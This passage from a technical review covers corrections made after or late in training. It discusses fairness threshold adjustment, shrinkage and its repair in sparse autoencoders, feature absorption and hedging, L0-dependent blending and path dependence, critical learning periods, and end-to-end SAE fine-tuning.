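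Most neural classifiers produce probabilities, which avoids this version of the problem. But Woodworth and colleagues give another example that doesn't rely on rounding. If the model can use only one feature, training with squared error again picks A. The correction then produces a constant prediction with a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the best prediction from X at ε = 0.1.

A large network has no such explicit limit. But if it learns A as a shortcut, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, its score may retain very little information about X for a correction to use.

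Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers should include the fairness requirement in training. Their own procedure trains an approximately fair model but still adjusts its outputs afterward, using fresh data.

### Comparisons on real data

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether such failures occur in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly US census records used to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. For each dataset, they compared 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, each with 50 settings.

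They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to output correction in two ways. Researchers often required output correction to equalize error rates exactly but let the competing methods fall somewhat short. These researchers also compared methods built on models of different accuracy, so a method could look better just because its model was more accurate to begin with.

To remove the advantage of a better model, Cruz and Hardt invented a step called unprocessing. For each model, including those trained for fairness, they chose the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy with no fairness requirement, to measure how accurate the underlying scores were. They then took the most accurate model and corrected its outputs to various degrees of equality. At every degree of equality, the corrected versions matched or beat all the other models. One leading method that built fairness into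 training took about ten times as long to train as the standard model it was based on.

The result is consistent with Woodworth and colleagues' examples because the starting scores are different. Cruz and Hardt suggest that methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, come close to the true probabilities on tables of census data. Hardt and colleagues proved that output correction is nearly optimal when the scores are close to the true probabilities. In Woodworth and colleagues' constructed examples, the starting model has discarded a useful feature.

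Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and the grouping-loss estimates are a reason for caution there. A score equals the true probability only if its calibration loss and grouping loss are both zero, and image classifiers had a substantial grouping loss on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

The correction also requires group labels. The census records list each person's race, so the correction can apply a different threshold to each group. A lender or an employer may not know an applicant's group, or may not be allowed to use it, and then can't use the method however good the score is.

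*FRAPPÉ* (Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) introduces an output correction that needs group labels only during fitting. The correction adds a term T(x) to the model's output, where T is a small trained function of all the input features x. The developer fits T to reduce a measure of unfairness while keeping the new outputs close to the old ones. For generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, the paper proves that this gives the same solution as adding the unfairness penalty during the original training. On five datasets, most of them standard in fairness research, the correction also matched the results of training with the penalty.

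Because T sees the original input, it could bring back the feature X that the first model ignored in Woodworth and colleagues' example.

### Changing the weights instead of the outputs

A developer who has the model's weights can also change them. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) compared four methods that change the weights with three that correct the outputs, including the one for equalized odds. The comparison used three tabular datasets and one of celebrity photographs. Each method's score was its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) if the remaining bias was below 0.05, and zero otherwise.

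The simplest of the four methods multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times and keeps the best version. Another adjusts one layer at a time. The other two use adversarial training, in which a second network learns to detect either the bias or the protected attribute, and the first network learns to reduce what the second can detect. Even the random method often did well on the tabular data, but on the photographs adversarial fine-tuning tended to do better than the simpler methods.

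Overall, changing the weights clearly worked better than changing the outputs. Savani and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, since the methods that changed weights could optimize the exact score used to judge them, while each output correction aimed only at its own measure of fairness. This resembles one of the problems Cruz and Hardt later identified. The starting models also differed. Savani and colleagues began with neural networks even for the tabular data, and a network whose scores are further from the true probabilities leaves more room for changing the weights to help.

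They also trained the same network from ten random starting points on each of three datasets. The amount of bias varied about ten times as much as the accuracy. Two networks with the same test accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of correction, and a developer who can train several networks may benefit from measuring the bias of each before choosing one to correct.

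## Rescaling the features of a sparse autoencoder

Temperature scaling fits one number for a whole classifier, while the corresponding repair for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) multiplies each feature's strength by a separate number. Researchers had good reason to expect this to work, because they could derive from the SAE's loss that the strengths would be too low, and by how much.

### How the penalty shrinks a feature

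An SAE has an encoder, which computes feature strengths f from a list of activations x, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W_enc is a direction along which the SAE measures one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the SAE adds to the reconstruction when the feature is active. So every feature has two learned directions, and nothing in the standard design forces them to agree. The dictionary consists of the decoder's directions. The standard loss is

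L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term is the L1 penalty. Researchers would rather penalize L0, the average number of active features, but a small change in a feature's strength usually doesn't change L0, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. The L1 penalty is a substitute with a useful gradient. However, an SAE could halve this penalty without changing its reconstructions by halving all its strengths and doubling the length of its decoder directions. To prevent this, researchers fix the length of each decoder direction at 1.

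Take the simplest case, a single feature with a true strength of 1 and a dictionary direction that is exactly right. If the SAE reports a strength of a, and c is the weight of the penalty, the loss is

(a − 1)² + ca

The derivative, 2(a − 1) + c, is zero at a = 1 − c/2. With c = 0.2, the SAE's activation is 0.9. For a true strength of g, the same calculation gives g − c/2, so the activation is too low by a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and anything up to 0.1 becomes zero.

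A single scaling factor can correct a feature exactly only if the feature always occurs at the same strength. For example, correcting 0.9 to 1 takes a factor of 1.11, but correcting 0.4 to 0.5 takes 1.25. Adding c/2, which is 0.1 here, whenever the feature is active would correct both cases. Neither method restores the weak occurrences that the SAE set to zero.

### The first repair

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey with drawing attention to shrinkage in February 2024. Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In five of the layers, the reconstructions were on average 84–89% as long as the original activations.

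To repair the SAEs, they inserted a scaling factor for each feature between the encoder and the decoder, removed the penalty and continued training with most of the SAE frozen. Without the penalty, only the frozen parts kept the number of active features low. They tried several choices of what to leave free:

| What the further training could change | Fall in squared error | Fall in perplexity gap |
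|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, with the penalty still on | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scaling factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scaling factors and the decoder's constant b_dec | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scaling factors and the whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. The perplexity gap is how much perplexity rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations.

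Wright and Sharkey also tried three versions that allowed some or all of the encoder to change. Far more features became active in each version, even when only the encoder's constants could change. An SAE with many active features is hard to interpret, so they set these versions aside.

Tuning the decoder brought the reconstructions in the five layers up to 92–98% of the original length, but more than 90% of the squared error remained. Some shortfall in length is normal for an imperfect reconstruction. The dictionary directions were free to move in this version but moved little. The average cosine between old and new directions was 0.983, or about 11 degrees.

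Wright and Sharkey name another cause of low strengths, regression dilution, which they say decoder tuning cannot fix. In a linear regression, noise in the input lowers the fitted slope. An SAE's encoder has noisy input because feature directions overlap, so other active features disturb its reading of each one. If the true strength has variance v and the noise has variance n, the best linear estimate multiplies the reading by v/(v + n). If n is a quarter of v, the factor is 0.8.

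That looks just like 20% shrinkage, but multiplying the estimate by 1.25 would increase the error because it would also amplify the noise. An encoder direction that picks up less interference would help, but the decoder-tuning repair doesn't change the encoder's directions.

The fitted scaling factors agreed only partly with the theory. Weak features got larger factors than strong ones, as the formula g − c/2 implies. But common features also got larger factors than rare ones, which the formula does not explain, because a feature's frequency drops out of the calculation. Dilution might explain this, since interference should make up more of a rare feature's readings, so a larger factor would help less. Wright and Sharkey had expected no relationship with frequency and did not test this explanation.

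### Confining the penalty to detection

An SAE's encoder has to detect which features are active and estimate how strong they are. Only detection needs a penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore designed the Gated SAE, which computes the two separately:

π = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag) where π > 0, and f = 0 elsewhere

Each row of W_mag is the corresponding row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive factor. Detection and estimation use the same direction for a feature and differ only in scale and offset, so separating them adds two parameters per feature. Giving them separate directions made the results slightly worse.

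The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of π, not to the strengths f used in the reconstruction. But the rule "active if π is above zero" passes no gradient back to W_gate and b_gate, so the reconstruction error cannot train them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a third loss term, which measures the error when x is reconstructed from the positive part of π through a frozen copy of the decoder. The penalty shrinks π, as it would shrink the feature strengths in any SAE, but this does little harm because the finished SAE uses only the sign of π.

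The copy is frozen so that these shrunken values can't influence the dictionary. When the researchers let the third term update the decoder too, performance fell. That fits their view that the penalty damages directions as well as strengths.

Separate detection also solves a problem that an ordinary SAE has whichever penalty is used to limit false alarms. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains the problem with a toy model. When a feature is absent, the encoder's reading tends to be low but not always negative. Suppose the reading is 1 when the feature is present and at most 0.3 when it is absent. An encoder with a plain ReLU can remove the false alarms by subtracting 0.3 from every reading, but this also lowers the reading for the real feature to 0.7. A threshold that sets only readings of 0.3 or less to zero removes the false alarms and leaves the real feature at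 1. Because a Gated SAE uses the same directions to detect features and to measure them, it is equivalent to an encoder with such a threshold, a function called JumpReLU.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones on GELU-1L (a single-layer language model), Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active features for the same fidelity. Training a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute per step, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features to keep the comparison fair.

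To measure shrinkage, they used

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

where E is the average over inputs. Dividing the reconstructions by γ minimizes their squared error. Comparing lengths, as Wright and Sharkey did, mixes shrinkage with the shortening that any imperfect reconstruction shows, whereas γ equals 1 whenever no overall rescaling would help. Gated SAEs had a γ of about 1. For ordinary SAEs it was below 1, and it fell further as the penalty grew.

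### The frozen-direction test

A Gated SAE might do better than an ordinary SAE because its strengths are right, because its directions are better, or both. To separate these possibilities on GELU-1L, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with the L1 penalty and froze all the weights. They then learned a scale and a shift for each feature and applied them to the frozen encoder's readings before estimating strengths. The original encoder still determined which features were active.

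The rescaled SAE has the same formula as a Gated SAE with a dictionary of the same size, so if it performs worse, the cause must be the values of the frozen weights, which were set in the first training run.

The new scales and shifts removed the shrinkage, but at a given number of active features they closed only a small part of the performance gap with the Gated SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to worse encoder and decoder directions.

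The size of the remaining gap depends on the measure, which here was "loss recovered". It is 100% if the language model predicts text as well with the reconstructions as with its own activations, and 0% if it does as badly as with all those activations set to zero. Zeroing activations harms prediction so much that even a poor SAE can score well, and a few percentage points can reflect a large difference in how well the model predicts text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports 98.2% for an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4, but with that SAE's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

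Ruling out shrinkage also does not fully establish that the directions explain the gap, because the test kept the rule for which features count as active fixed. Ordinary SAEs tend to have many features with tiny strengths, each of which adds as much to L0 as a strong feature but hardly improves the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning after training, which takes little compute, might close part of the gap.

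In some cases, Gao and colleagues got better results by training an SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then discarding its weakest activations than by training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity. Discarding activations is also a correction made after training, and it takes about as little compute as rescaling, but it changes which features are active and leaves the remaining activations unchanged.

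### A stronger encoder for the same dictionary

In an appendix, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the dictionaries alone by replacing the encoders with a search algorithm called gradient pursuit. For each input, the algorithm starts with no active features, adds the dictionary direction that best matches what is still unexplained, re-estimates the strengths of the active features, and repeats until it reaches a set number of features. It finds much better combinations than an encoder, which has to choose the features and their strengths in one step.

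With the search in place, the best ordinary dictionary came close to the best gated one, though gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most levels of sparsity. Much of the ordinary SAE's fault therefore seems to lie in its encoder, which selected and measured features badly even though the dictionary contained directions nearly as good as the gated SAE's.

A strong penalty apparently also distorts the decoder's directions, so some of the error comes from the dictionary. The best ordinary dictionary came from an SAE trained with a weak penalty, with about 99 features active on an average input, compared with about 20 for the best gated dictionary. Ordinary dictionaries trained at around 10 active features did worse than those trained at around 100, even when the search could use only 10. Someone who has already trained several SAEs could take the dictionary from one with a weak penalty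 and give it a better encoder.

As a repair, gradient pursuit has to run a search for every input, and it may find features that the language model does not use. Some researchers argue that a model is unlikely to use features that only an iterative search can detect, because it reads its own activations with simple layers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider this an open question. Better training, however, could not fully close the gap between an encoder and the search. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot always find the best sparse strengths, even when the activations contain enough information to determine them.

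Later work also found faulty encoder directions in other kinds of SAE. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) took the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions. This must equal 1 for a feature that reconstructs an input perfectly on its own, without constant terms. In all the modern SAE designs they examined, the features fell into two groups, one with dot products near zero.

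Features with low sums were less likely to reappear in another SAE (correlation 0.65) and somewhat less interpretable (correlation 0.32). When Brzozowski and Chung forced the sum to equal 1 throughout training, reconstruction improved and almost no features were permanently inactive. They regard this misalignment as a separate fault from shrinkage. Adding their constraint to a method that reduces shrinkage further improved results on most measures.

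### Refitting every strength

The frozen-direction test may have left so much error because it corrected each feature with only two numbers, a scale and a shift. Gao and colleagues ran a more flexible version. They recorded which features an SAE activated on each input, froze the decoder, and then chose the best non-negative strength for each active feature separately for each input.

They did this for SAEs with the L1 penalty and for TopK SAEs, which have no penalty and keep only the k largest readings on each input. Strengths rose on average in the L1 SAEs but not in the TopK ones, as one would expect if the penalty causes shrinkage. Reconstruction improved in both, but refitting closed only part of the gap between them, so the L1 SAEs must also have selected worse features, learned a worse dictionary, or both.

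Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiment where the true features are known. His toy network receives 32 features, each absent 95% of the time, and has to squeeze them into 8 dimensions. It drops 10 of them and represents the other 22. Bal trained SAEs on its activations and compared an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE at about four active features per input:

| | L1 SAE | TopK SAE |
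|---|---|---|
| Fall in squared error after refitting | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Average change in strengths | +22.5% | −0.05% |
| Share of the 22 features with a close dictionary direction | 77% | 100% |

Bal describes the first figure as 91% of the L1 SAE's "reconstruction gap", meaning the SAE's own squared error, not its distance from the TopK SAE. Shrinkage did not cause all of that error. Refitting removed 65% of the TopK SAE's error, even though that SAE's strengths were not too low on average. Refitting corrects every strength that is too high or too low on every input, which a fixed scale for each feature can't do.

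The refit does not change the last row of the table, because the decoder stayed frozen. Bal counts a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction has a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, which allows an angle of up to 26 degrees. On average over three training runs, the L1 SAE had no such direction for about 5 of the 22 features, and this was still true after the refit removed 91% of its error.

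Applying the percentages to the average errors Bal reports gives the refitted L1 SAE about a third of the refitted TopK SAE's error. Gao and colleagues saw nothing like this in language models, and an 8-dimensional toy problem may simply be easy to reconstruct. But the result shows that reconstruction error can be a very poor guide to how well an SAE recovers the true features.

The TopK SAEs could also reconstruct the data well while missing most of the true features. With 13 active features instead of 4, the reconstruction error was over 30 times smaller, but only 11% of the true features had a close dictionary direction. Thirteen directions are more than enough to fit almost any point in 8 dimensions, so the SAE could achieve a low error without finding the true ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats this as an identification problem, since accurate reconstruction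 alone doesn't determine the true directions.

Even a recovery score of 100% can be misleading. In the TopK SAE with that score, two of the 22 matching dictionary directions never became active when their feature was present, although they matched it almost perfectly. The toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Bal's score ignores the sign, so a single dictionary direction can count as a match for both features in a pair. But its strength can't be negative, so it responds to only one of them. For the other, its strength is zero, and rescaling leaves it at zero.

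No one has a list of the true features of a real language model, so SAEs are judged by substitute tests, which are weak evidence about whether their directions are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed at or near random values. The best of these explained 12–13% less of the variance than fully trained SAEs, but came within 5% of the fully trained ones at detecting known properties from a few features and at editing a model's behaviour. An encoder can evidently make up for much of the error in a dictionary's directions, at least on tests of this kind.

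Reconstruction scores can also hide large errors. In some language models, a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that an SAE trained on such a model can explain 99.96% of the variance and still miss a third of the variance outside that direction. To fix this, they remove the direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction.

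### SAEs without an L1 penalty

Most SAEs researchers train today don't need rescaling, because their training no longer penalizes feature strengths. TopK is the simplest way to avoid that penalty. It keeps only the k largest features, and reconstruction error alone determines how strong they should be.

TopK uses the same number of features on every input, however complicated. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this constraint by keeping the largest readings across a whole batch, so that an average of k features is active per input. In their experiments, some inputs used one feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that the features active on one input don't depend on the rest of the batch. At equal sparsity, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK.

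The other common design is the JumpReLU SAE from *Jumping Ahead*, which learns a threshold for each feature and penalizes L0 directly. Raising an active feature's strength from 1 to 2 does not change this penalty. L0 and the reconstruction both change in jumps as a threshold moves, so no single input provides a gradient for the threshold. Their averages over many inputs change smoothly, and *Jumping Ahead* estimates the slope of these averages from readings in a narrow window around the threshold.

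At any given sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 9B more faithfully than Gated SAEs and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs. A JumpReLU SAE, a Gated SAE with shared directions, and the repaired SAE from the frozen-direction test can all express the same functions, and they differ only in how training set their weights.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the public collections Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope both consist of JumpReLU SAEs. Barez and colleagues describe training with BatchTopK and then applying a JumpReLU threshold, a combination that Bussmann and colleagues introduced.

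Some researchers still favor the L1 penalty, partly because it avoids abrupt cut-offs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) keeps the penalty but reduces its weight for features that are often strongly active, which prevents most of their shrinkage. It also adds a small penalty on squared feature strengths for stability, which slightly lowered the explained variance in a test with independent features.

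Chaudhry and colleagues are mainly concerned with features that never become active. A feature that is never among the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and may stay inactive permanently. When they made the true directions in an artificial dataset strongly correlated, TopK SAEs lost over 95% of their features this way at typical sparsity levels, compared with about 41% for their own design. The comparison left out the extra loss term that normally revives inactive features in TopK training. With that term and better encoder initialization, only 7% of the features in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE were inactive, compared with up to 90% without such measures.

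Removing the L1 penalty also doesn't prevent absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one that should be active too.

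## Mixed features and late changes to the training setting

Rescaling cannot undo absorption, because the general feature's strength is exactly zero on inputs where it should be positive. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

### A general feature that goes silent

One of these SAEs, trained on Gemma 2 2B, has a feature that is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A more specific feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its dictionary direction contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction. That part is about a fifth as large as in the general feature, but the specific feature activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much. Deleting the specific feature reduced Gemma's preference for the correct first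 letter far more than deleting any other feature did. This effect almost vanished when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the specific feature's direction.

Training favors this arrangement because it needs fewer active features. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short". The two are at right angles, and each is present with strength 1, so the activations for "short" are s + w. An SAE with the directions s and w needs two active features to reconstruct them, with a total strength of 2. If the SAE has (s + w)/√2 in place of w, it needs one active feature with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it can use the active feature it saves to reduce the error elsewhere.

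In this example, a researcher can still recover the true strength of s by adding 0.71 times the specific feature's strength to the general feature's strength. To use such a formula on a real SAE, though, the researcher has to find every feature that has absorbed part of s, in a dictionary that may have tens of thousands of entries.

Chanin and colleagues tested the SAE on an artificial dataset with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general of the two, but it still recovered the two features outside that pair correctly.

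### Blending correlated features

The pressure for sparsity causes absorption, but minimizing reconstruction error can by itself also lead an SAE to learn wrong directions. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how an SAE with too few features to give each true feature its own direction blends correlated features together, which the paper calls hedging.

Take an SAE with a single feature and no constant terms. A true feature a occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with another feature, b, in a further 10%. The directions of a and b are at right angles, and both features have strength 1. If the SAE's direction is exactly a, it misses b completely in 10% of inputs, so its average squared error is 0.1. If the direction tilts towards b by an angle θ, the error becomes

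0.3 sin² θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

The reconstruction error is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.07. At that angle, the SAE reconstructs a alone slightly worse than before but the combination much better. When two features tend not to occur together, the SAE instead mixes in a negative amount of the missing one.

The L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, can prevent some hedging. In these experiments, a strong penalty kept two weakly correlated features separate, because a blend of them would have been active on more inputs. It did not prevent hedging when one feature occurred only with the other, or when the features were negatively correlated. BatchTopK SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B seemed to show more hedging than L1 SAEs, so removing the penalty may have increased it.

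A wider dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activations on their own. This reduces absorption, but the innermost parts are very narrow SAEs, so they hedge more.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new features, and trained on another 250 million. If an old direction contained part of a true feature that now had its own direction, the further training should have removed that part. The old directions moved along the new ones more than along random ones, at every dictionary size up to 65,536. A late change can therefore undo some blending if it adds a separate direction for the blended feature. However, the measurement does not show how much blending remained, and the late change took up half of the training.

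### Too few active features

An SAE with enough features to represent every true feature can still learn blends of them if too few can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made artificial data from 50 orthogonal true features, with random correlations and an average of 11 active per input. A BatchTopK SAE with 50 features and an L0 of 11 learned all the true directions. With an L0 of 5, every direction it learned was a blend. With an L0 of 18, it learned some blends, but many directions were still correct.

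The blends were not a failure of gradient descent, because they gave a lower error than the true features did. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the exact true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the blended dictionary would look better than the correct one. Two other tests on artificial data also found, as in Bal's toy network, that better reconstruction did not guarantee more accurate features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The features in that test occurred independently, so correlations between them cannot explain the poor recovery. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used correlated features, and the design with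 the best reconstruction did not learn the best features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, which means that some arbitrarily small change to it lowers the error. The proof starts from a correct dictionary and turns the direction of one feature, i, slightly towards another true feature, j. The new direction is (f_i + εf_j)/√(1 + ε²), where ε is a small number. If both features have strength 1 whenever they occur, the squared error changes as follows:

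| Input | Error with the correct direction | Error after the turn | Value at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i and j both present, but no place left for j | 1 | (1 − ε)²/(1 + ε²) | 0.80 |
| i present, j absent | 0 | ε²/(1 + ε²) | 0.01 |
| i and j both present and both active in the SAE | 0 | 2ε²/(1 + ε²) | 0.02 |

For small ε, the gain in the top row is about 2ε, while the losses in the other rows are about ε² and 2ε². Halving ε halves the gain but divides the losses by four, so the gain exceeds the losses when ε is small enough, no matter how rare the top row is.

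Gradient descent should therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In a smaller dataset, with five features and an average of two active, the researchers started an SAE at the exact solution and set L0 to 1.8. During training, its directions became blends of features.

The case in the top row occurs whenever an input contains more true features than the SAE allows active latents. With an ordinary TopK SAE, this can happen even if k equals the true average number of features per input, because some inputs contain more than the average. BatchTopK largely avoids this by letting the number of active latents vary between inputs.

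The proof does not fully match the experiments. It leaves out the SAE's constant terms and implies that any two features that sometimes occur together will blend. The experiments included a constant, and uncorrelated features stayed separate while negatively correlated ones blended with a negative sign. The constant can account for a feature's average contribution, which may explain the difference.

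### Moving L0 to the right value during training

If the wrong L0 causes the blends, correcting L0 and continuing to train might repair them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried this on the data with 50 features, where the correct L0 is 11. They started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both values steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps, and then trained both SAEs for 5,000 more steps at 11.

The SAE that started at 20 ended up with the correct features. The one that started at 2 recovered only partly and still had many wrong directions at the end.

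Both SAEs finished with the same loss, the same L0 and the same kind of data, so the difference came from the earlier training. This is path dependence, meaning that the final result depends on the order of training conditions, not only on the last one.

The asymmetry arises because the correct dictionary minimizes the loss only when L0 is at least 11. With an L0 above 11, it reconstructs every input exactly and the spare places add nothing, so the loss doesn't push the SAE away from it. With an L0 below 11, blends have a lower error than the correct features, and training moves every direction towards them. Once L0 rises to 11, the correct dictionary is the best one again, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the blends have by then settled into a local minimum that is hard to escape by gradient descent.

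*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a very small example of such a trap. The data contain two true features at right angles, which almost never occur together. The SAE also has two features, only one of which can be active at a time. Suppose one SAE feature responds equally to both true features, with a dictionary direction halfway between them, and the other SAE feature is never active. Turning the blended direction towards one true feature reduces the error on half the inputs and increases it equally on the rest, and the inactive feature receives no gradient. Training therefore stops there, although the correct dictionary would have zero error.

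The switching experiment used one artificial dataset, and the SAE that started too low had only 5,000 steps at the correct value of 11. The learning rate was constant, so a shrinking learning rate cannot explain the failure. The experiment does not show whether a larger learning rate or more steps at 11 would have repaired the SAE.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend starting with L0 too high and lowering it slowly. To recognize the right value, they use the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions. Blended directions are more similar when they share a component, so the average should be lowest when there is least blending. In the artificial data, it was lowest at an L0 of 11.

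For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the method suggests an L0 of about 200–250, while most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If that estimate is right, many public SAEs contain blends that raising L0 later might not remove. But in some layers the curve is nearly flat over a wide range. The 2024 study of absorption also found the cleanest first-letter features at a lower L0, roughly 25–100, in SAEs for the same model. Those results varied by letter, and the researchers warned against inferring a single best L0 from them.

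### Blurred images early in training

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, had earlier found path dependence in image classifiers. They trained networks on photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, which they blurred at first by shrinking each one to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging it again. After removing the blur, they trained every network for another 160 epochs, or passes through the dataset, so all the networks trained on the same number of sharp images regardless of their earlier training.

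If the blur lasted beyond the first 40–60 epochs, the network ended up with a higher error, up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage during the early phase of rapid learning and had little or no effect later. The researchers call this phase a critical learning period, by analogy with young animals. Kittens that cannot see through one eye during a certain period may never develop normal vision in that eye.

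Networks that first trained on upside-down images or with shuffled class labels soon caught up, so not every early fault did lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because a network trained on blurred images learns that images contain no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images. An L0 of 2 does similar harm because it makes a wrong set of directions temporarily useful.

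Later experiments found critical periods in other settings. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) studied a network that combined two views of an image. It found that if blurring early in training lasted long enough, usable information could no longer be decoded from one of the network's two pathways.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced the effect in a network simple enough to analyze. It has two parallel pathways of linear layers whose outputs are summed. When they blocked learning in one pathway at the start of training, the other learned everything, and the blocked pathway did not catch up afterwards. Blocking it late in training made almost no difference.

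In this network, the gradient for each pathway is proportional to the error that remains in the combined output. Once one pathway fits the data, almost no error is left for the other to learn from. This effect was stronger in deeper networks. It concerns where the network represents a feature, but the combined output was still correct. In a separate task, filling in the missing entries of a matrix, pretraining on a different task could make the final predictions worse.

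Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and found that the damage is largely reversible. The learning rate in the standard setup falls by 3% per epoch, so after 140 epochs of blur it is 1.4% of its starting value. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value when switching to sharp images, the gap in final accuracy almost closed.

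Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so the decline in learning rate cannot be the only cause. Pawlak's results suggest that the size of the learning rate after the switch matters most. Higher rates consistently led to better recovery, and a low constant rate of 0.001 could widen the gap. Lubana and colleagues also needed a large learning rate to break their classifier's reliance on the box.

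Resetting the learning rate is a substantial correction, since the network still trained on sharp images for 160 epochs, as long as a network trained from scratch. It also worked less well when Pawlak had corrupted the images of only some classes. The network then tended to misclassify images from clean classes as belonging to corrupted ones, even when its overall accuracy was high, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

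### A different loss for the last 5% of training

Some late changes work as well as using the same setting from the start. An SAE's reconstruction can have a small squared error and still disturb the language model's predictions, because the model is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. End-to-end training addresses this by running the language model on the reconstructions and adding a second term to the loss, the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. The gradient then passes through the language model, and training takes about four times as much compute.

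Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested whether an SAE needs this loss throughout training. Karvonen trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 500 million tokens, some with the combined loss from the beginning and others with squared error alone before switching to the combined loss for the last 25 million tokens. With 40, 80 or 160 active features, the SAEs that switched late did as well as the others or better, and took about half as long to train. With 20 active features, they did worse and had not finished converging.

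Replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstructions raises the language model's prediction loss, and the short fine-tune removed 20–50% of this increase.

The error that the fine-tune repairs seems to be simple. Karvonen obtained more than half of the benefit with a rank-2 change to each of the SAE's weight matrices, which can alter a matrix's output along only two directions. Adding a small layer after an unchanged SAE gave about 60% of the benefit, but adding one to an already fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further benefit. These corrections therefore appear to remove much the same error.

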